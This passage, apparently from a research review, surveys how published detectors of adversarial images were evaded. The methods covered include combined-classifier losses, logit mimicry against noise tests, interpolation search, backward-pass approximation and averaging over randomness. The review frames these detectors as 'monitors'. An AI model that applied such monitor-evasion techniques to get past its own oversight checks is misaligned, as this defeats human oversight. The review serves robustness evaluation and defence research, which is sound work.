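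Both calculations use Euclidean distance, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget limits each colour value separately. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD with both kinds of limit. With a limit on each value, the budget needed for a successful attack grew in proportion to d/m rather than its square root, so halving the available dimensions doubled it. Even so, attacks on an ImageNet network became much less successful only when fewer than about 10% of the dimensions were available.

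The blocked directions in these results are random, and a well-designed monitor would block better-chosen ones. In the extreme case, a monitor could reject any input that changes any activation in some layer. Evasion would then be impossible, because the classifier's output depends on those activations. But the monitor would be useless, because it would also reject every other normal image.

In a real network, w and v also change from one image to the next, and the attacker may have several quite different ways to cause an error. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimates how many by treating the loss as linear near an image and looking for successful changes at right angles to each other. Under that approximation, a budget five times the minimum allows up to 5², or 25, such changes. A monitor that measures a single direction cannot be closely aligned with all 25.

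*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for such changes on 500 images that a standard ImageNet network classified correctly. For 30% of the images, it found more than 50 such changes. After the network was trained on attacks from several networks, only a small fraction of images had that many. This agrees with the linear picture, in which an evasive image is much more likely to exist when the classifier is easy to fool.

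### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack looks for the smallest successful change to an image, so the results show directly how much larger that change must be when a detector is present. They measured the change as a Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Some detectors failed with little or no change to the attack. One blurred each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classifying it. This undid 80% of ordinary low-confidence attacks. But blurring is differentiable, so Carlini and Wagner could compute the gradient through the blur and the classifier together, and the attack then needed no larger a change to the image than before. Another detector compared whole sets of images statistically. It could not tell 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from normal ones, even though the attacker had not tried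 to evade it. A third applied a chain of classifiers to the hidden layers and wrongly flagged over 90% of normal images.

For detectors that are neural networks themselves, Carlini and Wagner turned the two conditions for evasion into one. Let Z₁ to Z_N be the classifier's logits and D the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. They defined a combined classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial":

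- for each ordinary class i, Gᵢ = Zᵢ
- for the extra class, G_{N+1} = (D + 1) · max Zⱼ

Suppose the largest logit is 8, for "ship". If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and is G's output. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and G's output is "ship". Any truck image that G classifies as a ship therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on G without balancing two separate losses. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is close to linear, so its gradient stays about the same size throughout the search.

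They applied this function to a separate network that checked the image itself for attacks, and to Metzen and colleagues' detector. Another defence had retrained the classifier to recognise attacks as an "adversarial" class, so an ordinary attack on the retrained network was enough. The attacks on the two MNIST defences succeeded every time.

| Detector | Dataset | Mean change without it | Mean change with it | Ratio |
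|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate network reading the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network reading hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | – | 1.1 | about 5 |

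A change of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.4% of the pixel range per colour value, which is too small to see. The 34% increase comes from a detector that Carlini and Wagner found very hard to train. Their best version caught 81% of strong attacks by an attacker who didn't know about the detector, but it also flagged 28% of normal images.

Kernel density estimation raised costs more. This detector compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images in the predicted class, and flags the image if few are close by. Carlini and Wagner added this penalty to the attack:

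max( −log KDE(x′) − q, 0 )

KDE(x′) is the estimated density and q is the median of −log KDE on the training images. This penalty has the same form as the general one above, with −log KDE as the score and q as the threshold. When the penalty reaches zero, the altered image looks more typical than half of the training images, so the defender cannot catch it without rejecting about half of all normal images.

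The attack first fooled the classifier, then started from that result to lower the detector's score. Using two stages allowed a different weight for each. The final MNIST images had changed enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the attack didn't need the detector penalty, because 80% of ordinary adversarial images already had a higher density than the originals.

### A signal from blank borders

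One of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, which expresses each image as a weighted sum of patterns. The first patterns account for most of the variation among training images, and the last account for almost none. On MNIST, the last patterns had far larger weights in attacked images than in normal digits, and this difference looked like a basic property of adversarial examples.

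Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between normal and attacked MNIST images to the way the dataset was made. Each digit sits in the middle of a larger blank square, so pixels near the border are nearly always zero. The last patterns consist mostly of these pixels. Ordinary attacks change them slightly because nothing in the attacker's objective discourages it, but an attacker can leave these border pixels unchanged and still fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, where images fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and attacked images.

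In terms of the linear illustration, the monitor's direction was almost at right angles to anything the classifier needed. The monitor separated normal and attacked digits almost perfectly, but this didn't show how hard it would be to evade. A related defence trained a classifier on only the first few patterns, so that the attacker could not exploit the others. A simple network trained on 25 patterns was almost three times harder to fool than one trained on all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more accurate and harder to fool than the defended network.

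### Dropout uncertainty and a failed first attempt

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. The dropout detector leaves it on, runs each image through the network about 30 times and adds up the variances of the output probabilities to get a score, U(x). The detector caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

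Carlini and Wagner first tried the combined classifier G again, replacing D with the amount by which U(x) exceeds its threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, so it would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there. They investigated why the attack had failed and found the same problem as in their 2016 comparison. The detector computes U from probabilities, not logits, so the size of U varies too much during the search for any single weight to work.

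They then dropped U from the objective. They fixed K random dropout patterns, which gave K slightly different networks, and added up the ordinary attack losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

If all K networks confidently give the attacker's class, other random versions very probably will too, so their outputs hardly vary and U stays low. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 98% of images.

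The attacker therefore doesn't need a useful gradient from the monitor's own formula. They can instead optimise any quantity that is easier to work with, as long as improving it also lowers the score. Another indirect approach is to copy the logits of a normal image.

Dropout made evasion harder but not impractical. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken", because evading it on CIFAR-10 took a change five times larger. They attribute this to the random networks, since a change that works on all of them can't rely on the details of any one. But even a change of 1.1 is only about 2% of the pixel range when spread evenly, and people could not see it.

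### Balancing the two goals

Attackers who use a simple weighted sum still have trouble choosing the weight λ. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a common failure called perturbation waste, in which the search pushes the monitor's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. A weight that works at the start may also be wrong later. Attackers can mistake a failure caused by either problem for robustness in the defence.

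They proposed two attacks that don't need λ. The selective version lowers the task loss until the classifier gives the target class, then lowers the monitor's score, and switches back whenever the class is lost. The orthogonal version also removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. When it lowers the task loss, it moves at right angles to the monitor's gradient, as the linear attacker does by following w − (cos θ) v. It recalculates both gradients at every step because they change with the image.

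Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four newer detectors. They set each detector to a 5% false positive rate and chose a random wrong class for each image. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave that class and the detector didn't flag the image.

| Detector | Success in designers' tests | Best success, budget 0.01 | Best success, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
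| Activations compared with planted "honeypot" patterns | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Network reading dense-layer activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Disagreement between two versions of the classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The last detector uses the image rather than the model's internals, and it rounds pixel differences, which blocks the gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and trained their own detector network on the same statistics, so this result applies to a modified version of the published defence.

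The larger budget is about 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10. At the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded against the detector that reads dense-layer activations on 83% of images, and the orthogonal attack succeeded on 37%. So at least 45% of the images had an evasive version that the orthogonal attack failed to find. The 17% on which the selective attack failed may have had no evasive version within that budget, or a better search might have found one.

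## How were the noise-response and squeezing detectors defeated?

When Roth and colleagues attacked their own detector on the Wide ResNet, it still flagged 71.4% of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked it on the same type of network, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, and it flagged none of their images. Both groups averaged their attack's objective over random noise, but Roth and colleagues rewarded a wrong answer, while Tramèr and colleagues rewarded output scores that resembled those of a normal image.

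### The two parts of the noise score

The detector measures how much noise raises a rival class's logit relative to the predicted class's logit. Tramèr and colleagues split this quantity into two terms. For a predicted class y and a rival class z:

g(x, z) = s₁ + s₂

s₁ = average over η of [ f(x + η, z) − f(x + η, y) ]

s₂ = f(x, y) − f(x, z)

The term s₁ is the rival class's average lead on noisy copies of the image, so it is positive if noise tends to put the rival ahead. The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead on the image without noise, so it measures the network's confidence. To evade the detector, an attacker needs the sum of s₁ and s₂ to be normal for every rival class.

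In the earlier invented example, a truck that the network classified as a ship had log-odds of −5 without noise and −1 with it. That gives s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 5, which sum to 4. The table compares this image with three other invented versions of the same truck. As before, the normal mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 2.

| How the attacker made the image | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Standardised score |
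|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | −1 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 (flagged) |
| Smallest successful change | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.5 (flagged) |
| PGD averaged over noise | −5 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 (flagged) |
| Normal confidence and normal stability | −1.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 (passes) |

An attack that stops just past the boundary keeps s₂ small, but noise then pushes the image back towards "truck", which makes s₁ large. Averaging PGD over noise keeps s₁ small, because the network still classifies the noisy copies as "ship". But it doesn't limit s₂, and the loss keeps improving as the network becomes more confident.

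A very stable wrong answer can still trigger the detector. Suppose every logit of the last image in the table were ten times larger, with and without noise. Each noisy copy would rank the classes in the same order as before, so the answer would be just as stable. But s₁ would be −16 and s₂ would be 20, and their sum of 4 would trigger the detector.

Roth and colleagues took their noise-averaging method from Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, and regarded it as the optimal strategy against randomised defences. The method suited the dropout detector, which measures only how much the output probabilities vary, so extra confidence doesn't hurt the attacker. Against the noise test, however, extra confidence raises s₂. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers commonly make this kind of mistake, reusing an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the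 new one.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that in a logistic-regression model, confidence depends on the distance to the decision boundary, which also determines how well the prediction withstands Gaussian noise. An image with normal confidence would therefore have normal stability too. In a deep network, an image can have normal confidence without normal stability, so the attacker has to control both.

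### Copying the logits of normal images

Hosseini and colleagues controlled both by giving the attacker a target for each. They took normal images that the network classified as ships, for example, and averaged their ten logits to get a clean profile, h. They then added noise to the same images and averaged again to get a noisy profile, h′. Their logit mimicry attack uses PGD to minimise the distance to both profiles:

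ℓ(x′) = 0.25 · ‖f(x′) − h‖ + 0.75 · ‖f(x′ + η) − h′‖

The clean profile sets a normal level of confidence, and the noisy profile sets a normal response to noise. The loss also causes the misclassification, because the network classifies an image with the logits of a typical ship as a ship.

This loss does not include the detector's thresholds or any other part of its formula. The detector's decision depends only on the ten clean logits and the ten average noisy logits. If an attacker could reproduce all twenty values from a normal image exactly, any rule that uses only those values would give both images the same result. A real attack only approximates them, so its success against a given rule has to be tested experimentally.

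Hosseini and colleagues therefore tried the attack on both Roth and colleagues' statistical test and a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained the network to tell normal images from attacked ones using the same twenty numbers, and it could pick up irregularities other than a drift towards the true class. With very weak noise, at a false positive rate of 1%, the network caught 97.8% of ordinary attacks, far more than the statistical test.

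The classifier was a ResNet-56 that correctly labelled 92.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test images. Each attack used 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 to target a chosen wrong class, and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector flagged at a false positive rate of 5%. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the pixel range.

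| Detector | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged normal images more often than mimicry images. Hosseini and colleagues tried four strengths of noise, and the mimicry figures in the table are the highest they found. With the two strongest, the statistical test caught no mimicry images. The attacked images still looked unchanged to a person, and the true class was not the most likely one at any noise level. Plots of the surrounding images no longer showed the adversarial cone.

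The ordinary attack in this comparison was unusually easy to catch because its loss rewarded widening the target logit's lead over all the others until it reached 50, which encourages a very large s₂. The noise-averaged version pursued the same goal on both clean and noisy copies, so it shared this weakness. Even so, in one setting, with a 1% false positive rate and the noise used in the table, the statistical test caught only 3.6% of its images. Stronger noise raised that to 58–78%, so a defender could have countered this attack by changing the noise, but the same change did not help against mimicry. Hosseini and colleagues also retrained their detector on mimicry images, and an attacker who adapted again still evaded it.

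Tramèr and colleagues developed a very similar attack independently and ran it on the detector code that Roth and colleagues had released. Instead of an average profile, they copied the logits of a single normal image from another class. Their first version ignored noise and minimised only the squared distance between the clean logits:

‖f(x′) − f(xₜ)‖²

Here xₜ is the normal image whose logits the attacker copies. The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attack images with one source of noise and 10% with ten combined. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the different thresholds the combined detector needs to keep its false positive rate fixed.

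Averaging the same matching objective over noise then reduced detection to 0%, below the false positive rate. The earlier attack, which aimed for normal confidence but ignored noise, was detected 17% of the time. Roth and colleagues' attack, which accounted for noise but did not aim for normal confidence, was detected 71.4% of the time. Most of what the detector caught in their defence-aware test was therefore probably excess confidence.

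### Between two opposed checks

Yu and colleagues designed their detector with this sort of attacker in mind. It combines a check for stability under noise with a check for closeness to a decision boundary, measured in gradient steps. Their own attacks seemed to confirm that passing both checks was hard. Even on CIFAR-10, where they advised against using the detector, it caught at least 37.4% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 20%.

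The objective of the attack behind these results was a sum of four terms, one for fooling the classifier and three for evading the checks. Only the first had an adjustable weight, which Yu and colleagues had set high enough to keep the success rate against the classifier near 100%. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term dominated and that the other three hardly affected the final image.

They also found that the code for the PGD attack left out the sign function, so it moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The gradient of the usual loss can be around 1 when the network is undecided and below 0.00001 when it is confident, so the attack hardly changed some images. Two standard loss functions usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other, but because of this error they gave 8.5% and 32% in one of Yu and colleagues' tests.

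The detector used the same routine to count steps, so a high count could mean that an image was far from a boundary or just that the gradient was tiny. Yu and colleagues had already noticed that one of their step counts was useless on CIFAR-10, because the network was so confident on normal images that the search took too long. Tramèr and colleagues' result applies to the detector as published. They thought standard PGD would probably have improved it, but left open by how much.

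Their attack avoided gradients through the detector altogether. They first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD, with the sign function, to get a confidently misclassified image x′. They then searched the straight line between it and the original image x:

x(α) = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The interpolated image is the original at α = 0 and the attacked image at α = 1. Every image in between is within the budget, because it contains only a fraction α of the full change.

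In an invented example, suppose the model starts classifying the image on one such line as a ship at α = 0.2. Its prediction is stable enough under noise from 0.3 upwards, and the image is close enough to a boundary up to 0.45. The attacker first tries 0.5, where the image is stable but too far from a boundary, so they move back to 0.25. There the image is too sensitive to noise, so they try 0.375, which passes both checks. If an image fails both checks at once, the attacker starts again from a new x′.

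Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes because the detector runs its own attack on every candidate. The search also missed some images that needed an α below 0.0001. Halving the interval at each step instead gets below 0.0001 in 14 steps.

The search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged nothing on either. These attacks used Yu and colleagues' large budget of 0.1, which is the right one for testing their claim, but the result doesn't show how often the search would succeed at 8/255.

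As Yu and colleagues had observed, moving an image away from the boundary helps it pass the noise check but makes it more likely to fail the boundary check. This trade-off prevents evasion only if the image fails the boundary check before it becomes stable enough to pass the noise check. In the invented example, the image passes the noise check at 0.3 and doesn't fail the boundary check until 0.45, so it passes both in between. Some overlap like this is hard for a defender to avoid, because normal images have to pass both checks. Normal images also vary widely on all three of the detector's measurements, which Yu and colleagues gave as the reason for their high false positive rate. Tightening the thresholds to remove the overlap would have rejected even more normal images.

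### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the network's probabilities on an image with those on simplified copies. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version that made one copy by rounding the colours to fewer levels and another by smoothing the image with a median filter. The detector flagged an image if the probabilities for any two of the original, rounded and smoothed versions differed by more than 0.3076 in total.

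Smoothing was easier to handle than rounding because the attacker can put the filter inside the network and compute gradients through both. Rounding blocks the gradient, so He et al. ran the attack from several random starting points, checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and kept the successful image closest to the original. To attack the full detector, they took gradients from the unsqueezed and smoothed versions of the image and used the rounded version only to check the detector's score.

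The attack succeeded on every image except in one MNIST setting, where it succeeded on 99%. The table gives the average size of the change to an image as a Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Rounding reduced the pixel values to 2 levels on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour rounding only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
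| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing barely increased how much an attacker had to change an image, and stronger smoothing could reduce it. With a 5 × 5 filter on MNIST, the average change needed was 0.612, less than half the change needed without smoothing.

On CIFAR-10, evading the full detector took a smaller change (about 0.601) than evading colour rounding alone (0.945). But an image that evades the full detector will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too, because the detector requires similar probabilities on the original and rounded images. The smallest change that defeats rounding should therefore be no larger than about 0.601. The attack on rounding probably failed to find the closest evasive images because it had no gradient through the rounding step.

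On CIFAR-10 the detector scored the evasive images as more normal than the original photographs, with an average of 0.168 compared with 0.225. A distance of 0.601 spread evenly over the image is about 1% of the pixel range per colour value. He and colleagues also call the changes on MNIST small, but a distance of 4.76 spread the same way is about 17% of the pixel range per pixel.

Xu and colleagues, who designed feature squeezing, objected that this attack had no limit on how far it could change a pixel. They tested an informed attacker on MNIST, using He and colleagues' code against a newer detector with a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. The attack succeeded on 68% of images. In those images, the most heavily altered pixel had changed by 79% of its range on average, and many digits looked obviously wrong. The objection is fair for MNIST, where rounding to black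 and white does remove small changes, but it is much weaker for colour photographs. Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on colour photographs because they had no version of their third squeezer, non-local smoothing, that worked with the attack code.

Yu and colleagues attacked feature squeezing to compare it with their own detector. Where a step blocked the gradient, they computed gradients as if that step left the image unchanged. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.1, and feature squeezing was set to flag 20% of normal images. It flagged attacked images less often than that, catching 7.4% and 9.6% of the images from two attacks on CIFAR-10, and 0.3% and none on ImageNet.

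Attackers may not need to know about the squeezing. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that their detector did worst against cruder attacks that make larger changes.

### Several detectors at once

Warren He and colleagues tested whether several detectors combined would cover each other's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, they combined three that Carlini and Wagner had already beaten individually: a separate network that reads the image, Metzen and colleagues' network that reads hidden layers, and the kernel density test on the last hidden layer. The combination flagged an image if any of the three did.

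He et al. adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack slightly, replacing the single detector score in its combined classifier with the highest of the three detectors' scores. In every case they found an image that fooled the classifier and evaded all three detectors. The average change to the image rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three. A change of 0.18 is about 0.3% of the pixel range per colour value, which is too small to see.

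To find out why the combination added so little, they made images that evaded one detector and tried them on the other two.

| Images made to evade | Also evaded the image-reading network | Also evaded the hidden-layer network | Also evaded the density test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density test | 21% | 18% | – |

An attacker who had beaten either of the two networks had usually already beaten the density test. In terms of the earlier linear illustration, the three detectors blocked partly overlapping directions, so adding another removed few of the attacker's remaining options. Three detectors that measured unrelated things would not necessarily do better, because a random direction is easy to avoid.

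He and colleagues also tested a design whose parts were meant to work together. It combined a general MNIST classifier with a set of specialists, each trained to distinguish either a subset of the digits that attacks tend to confuse or the remaining digits. The designers expected that no attack would fool all the relevant specialists at once, so a drop in average confidence would reveal it. He and colleagues minimised the sum of the attack losses for all the relevant classifiers. They kept only images with higher confidence than the average normal digit, and still succeeded every time. The changes to the images were 6% larger than for a single classifier at similar confidence.

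### Signals that belonged to the attacks

Each of these detectors relied on the assumption that new attacked images would share the properties of those researchers already had. The mimicry images are counterexamples because they lie within the budget and the network misclassifies them, yet they respond to noise much as normal images do. Carlini and Wagner had likewise concluded from the ten detectors they studied that properties researchers thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

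There is little reason to doubt the individual results. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences in their study, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. However, the results come from a limited set of models. Both attacks on the noise test used CIFAR-10, and neither group repeated them on the five ImageNet networks for which Roth and colleagues had reported detection rates above 99%. The perturbation budget on ImageNet was only 2/255, which makes it harder to copy another image's logits.

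The noise test's usefulness also varied with the dataset when attackers did not have the network's weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) had attackers train a copy of the defended classifier on its outputs and then attack the copy. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, the noise test improved the defence by 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, one of the better results among the nine defences they studied. The improvement was 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. This suggests that the test has some value against weaker attackers, but that a defender can't assume it will work as well on other kinds of images.

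Copying logits and searching between two images have since become tests for new detectors. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used both on its own detector. It also calculated that a 100-step attack aimed directly at the detector's statistic would take more than four hours for each CIFAR-10 image. That would be impractical for many images, but the mimicry results show that an attacker may have another objective that needs less computation and lowers the same score.

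*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that includes a more refined stability test. The detector tunes a few image transformations so that they change the network's hidden activations on normal images but leave its predictions unchanged, then treats an unstable prediction as a sign of attack. Because the tuning uses only normal images, it can make their predictions more stable, but it doesn't ensure that predictions on adversarial examples are unstable.

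Mimicry may be much harder on a classifier trained to resist attack. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Logan Engstrom and others, who found it difficult to change an image so that its logits match those of another class when the network is adversarially trained. Tramèr's group expected their attack to fail against the noise test combined with such a network, and left open whether a better attack would succeed. The successful attacks on the noise test were against networks without adversarial training, where a budget of 8/255 was enough to give an image of a truck the logits of an ordinary ship image.

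## Does it help to hide the gradient, add randomness or keep the monitor secret?

A defender who cannot rule out evasive images can still try to stop attackers from finding them. Designers have built networks whose gradients are wrong or undefined, made the model or monitor behave randomly, and kept its parameters secret. These methods all make the search harder, but tests with weak attacks have often made them look much more protective than they were.

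### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking means that a defence lacks useful gradients for an attacker to follow. Suppose a monitor rounds its score to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded score, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to search for an evasive image. Any images that evade the monitor still exist, and larger changes still move the score.

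*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference that argued for robustness in the white-box setting. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation budgets the designers had set.

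Their main tool was backward-pass approximation. The attacker runs the real network forwards, so the outputs are correct. When computing the gradient backwards, the attacker replaces the step that blocks it with a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. If a network f first applies a rounding step r, then r(x) is close to x, and the attacker can act as if r had a slope of 1:

∇ₓ f(r(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = r(x)

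The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more steps. If the attacker also uses the smooth function on the forward pass, the attack works far worse or not at all, because it then targets a different network.

One of the defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jump at each level with a ramp on the backward pass. The table compares their results with the designers' results for four of the defences, without adversarial training.

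| What the defence does to the image | Dataset | Accuracy in designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilds it from altered pixels or clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizes and pads it at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moves it towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against an MNIST defence that replaces each digit with the closest output of a generative network. The attack worked on 45% of images.

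Another of the seven was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how far an input lies from its neighbours. The detector missed confidently misclassified images even when the attacker didn't know about it and needed no gradient through it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, saw the same failure on four image-recognition tasks. When they raised the attack's confidence setting from 0 to 50, the detection rate fell below 2% on every task.

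Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients, including that a single-step attack may do better than a repeated one, an attack may fail on some images even with an unlimited budget, and attacks without access to the gradient may beat attacks with it. The last of these appeared when designers combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Their white-box attack left the network 80% accurate, but images made to attack a different network cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those images too, so the 80% figure mainly reflected a poor attack. Backward-pass approximation cut accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

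### The k-winners-take-all network

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) aims to make the gradient undefined. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer outputs 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, it keeps the first two. If a tiny change to the image swaps the middle two values, the layer keeps the third output instead of the second. The next layer gives these outputs different weights, so its result jumps. In a wide network with many such layers, almost any change to the image causes a jump somewhere.

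Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth function that could replace this step, and expected the errors of any approximation to build up across layers. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, keeping a tenth of each layer's outputs and using the usual attack budget of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed accuracy under attack as 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Standard networks of the same design scored 0% and 43.6% in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

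Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. They then plotted how the network's scores changed near an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when pixels changed by less than 0.1% of their range, so the gradient at any point applied only to the stretch containing that point.

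An attacker can instead measure the slope over a longer distance from the outputs alone. To find the slope of a score s in a direction u, the attacker moves the image a distance h each way and compares the results:

slope ≈ ( s(x + hu) − s(x − hu) ) / 2h

If the rounded score from the earlier example is 7 after a move of 4 in one direction and 5 after a move of 4 in the other, the slope is about (7 − 5)/8, or 0.25. The attacker can estimate this slope without the monitor's formula or gradient.

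Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial images, and the masked gradient had weakened the attack used for training as well as the one used for testing.

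The new attack used about two million perturbed copies of each image, compared with 40 steps in the original test. An attacker with a copy of the network needs only more computing time to do this. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificial limits on an attacker's computing power are not meaningful, and that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

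### Averaging over random draws

A random monitor gives the same image a different score each time, so the gradient from one run may be misleading. But it still has an expected score, which is the average over its random draws r:

S(x) = average over r of s(x, r)

The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, which an attacker can estimate from n draws of their own:

∇ₓ S(x) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ s(x, rᵢ)

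This technique is called expectation over transformation. The attacker needs to know how the monitor draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw next.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and an attacked image's score varies around an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker lowers the average to 4, the monitor still flags the image half the time. Lowering it to 2 reduces the detection rate to about 2%, assuming normally distributed scores. Randomness therefore makes the attacker lower the score further than a fixed monitor would. But the scores of ordinary images vary too, so the defender may have to raise the threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

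Athalye and colleagues defeated a CIFAR-10 network that randomly switches off some of its units, and they needed only ten random draws per attack step. Accuracy fell to 0% at the usual perturbation size. It stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The network's designers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. In another paper, the designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible".

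### What randomness costs the attacker

Averaging takes more computation, and the attacker usually has to change the image more, as with the dropout detector. Carlini and Wagner found that an image that fools every random draw is about as hard to make as one that fools a model the attacker has never seen. At the time, they considered randomness the most promising direction for future defences.

Noisy gradients can also make an attack fail even when the defence is weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, built a classifier that averages its predictions over randomly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered copies of an image. They tested it on ten ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The standard attack, which averages gradients over the random transformations, left the classifier 70.8% accurate.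 An attack with a better loss and an optimiser suited to noisy gradients left it 6.3% accurate. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, with accuracies of 33.8% and 29.9% respectively.

They also re-tested an earlier defence of this type, whose designers had attacked it by training small networks to approximate the transformations on the backward pass. That attack left 52.3% accuracy. Using exact gradients wherever they existed cut accuracy to 25.2%. Treating every transformation as if it left the image unchanged cut it to 36.5%, so the attack worked better without the trained networks. One reason was that each output pixel in those networks could depend only on inputs up to ten pixels away, while a crop can move a pixel much further. A poor backward-pass approximation can therefore make an attack much weaker.

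Evidence is mixed on whether randomness helps monitors of hidden activations. Shan and colleagues train a classifier to contain "honeypots", patterns that push any image towards a chosen class, so an attacker's search tends to find them. The detector flags images whose activations resemble a honeypot's signature. It caught at least 94% of the images produced by standard attacks, at a 5% false positive rate.

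In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the detection rate of the basic version to 0%, with an AUROC of 0.02. Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5% of neurons, a choice the defender can change at any time. In what they called preliminary results, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40% on MNIST. The honeypot detector that Bryniarski and colleagues evaded also ignored a random sample of neurons, and its designers confirmed that the images got past it. But it ignored the same neurons when it created the signature and when it checked an image, so we can't infer from this result how well a detector would do if it changed the sample for every image.

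### What randomness costs the defender

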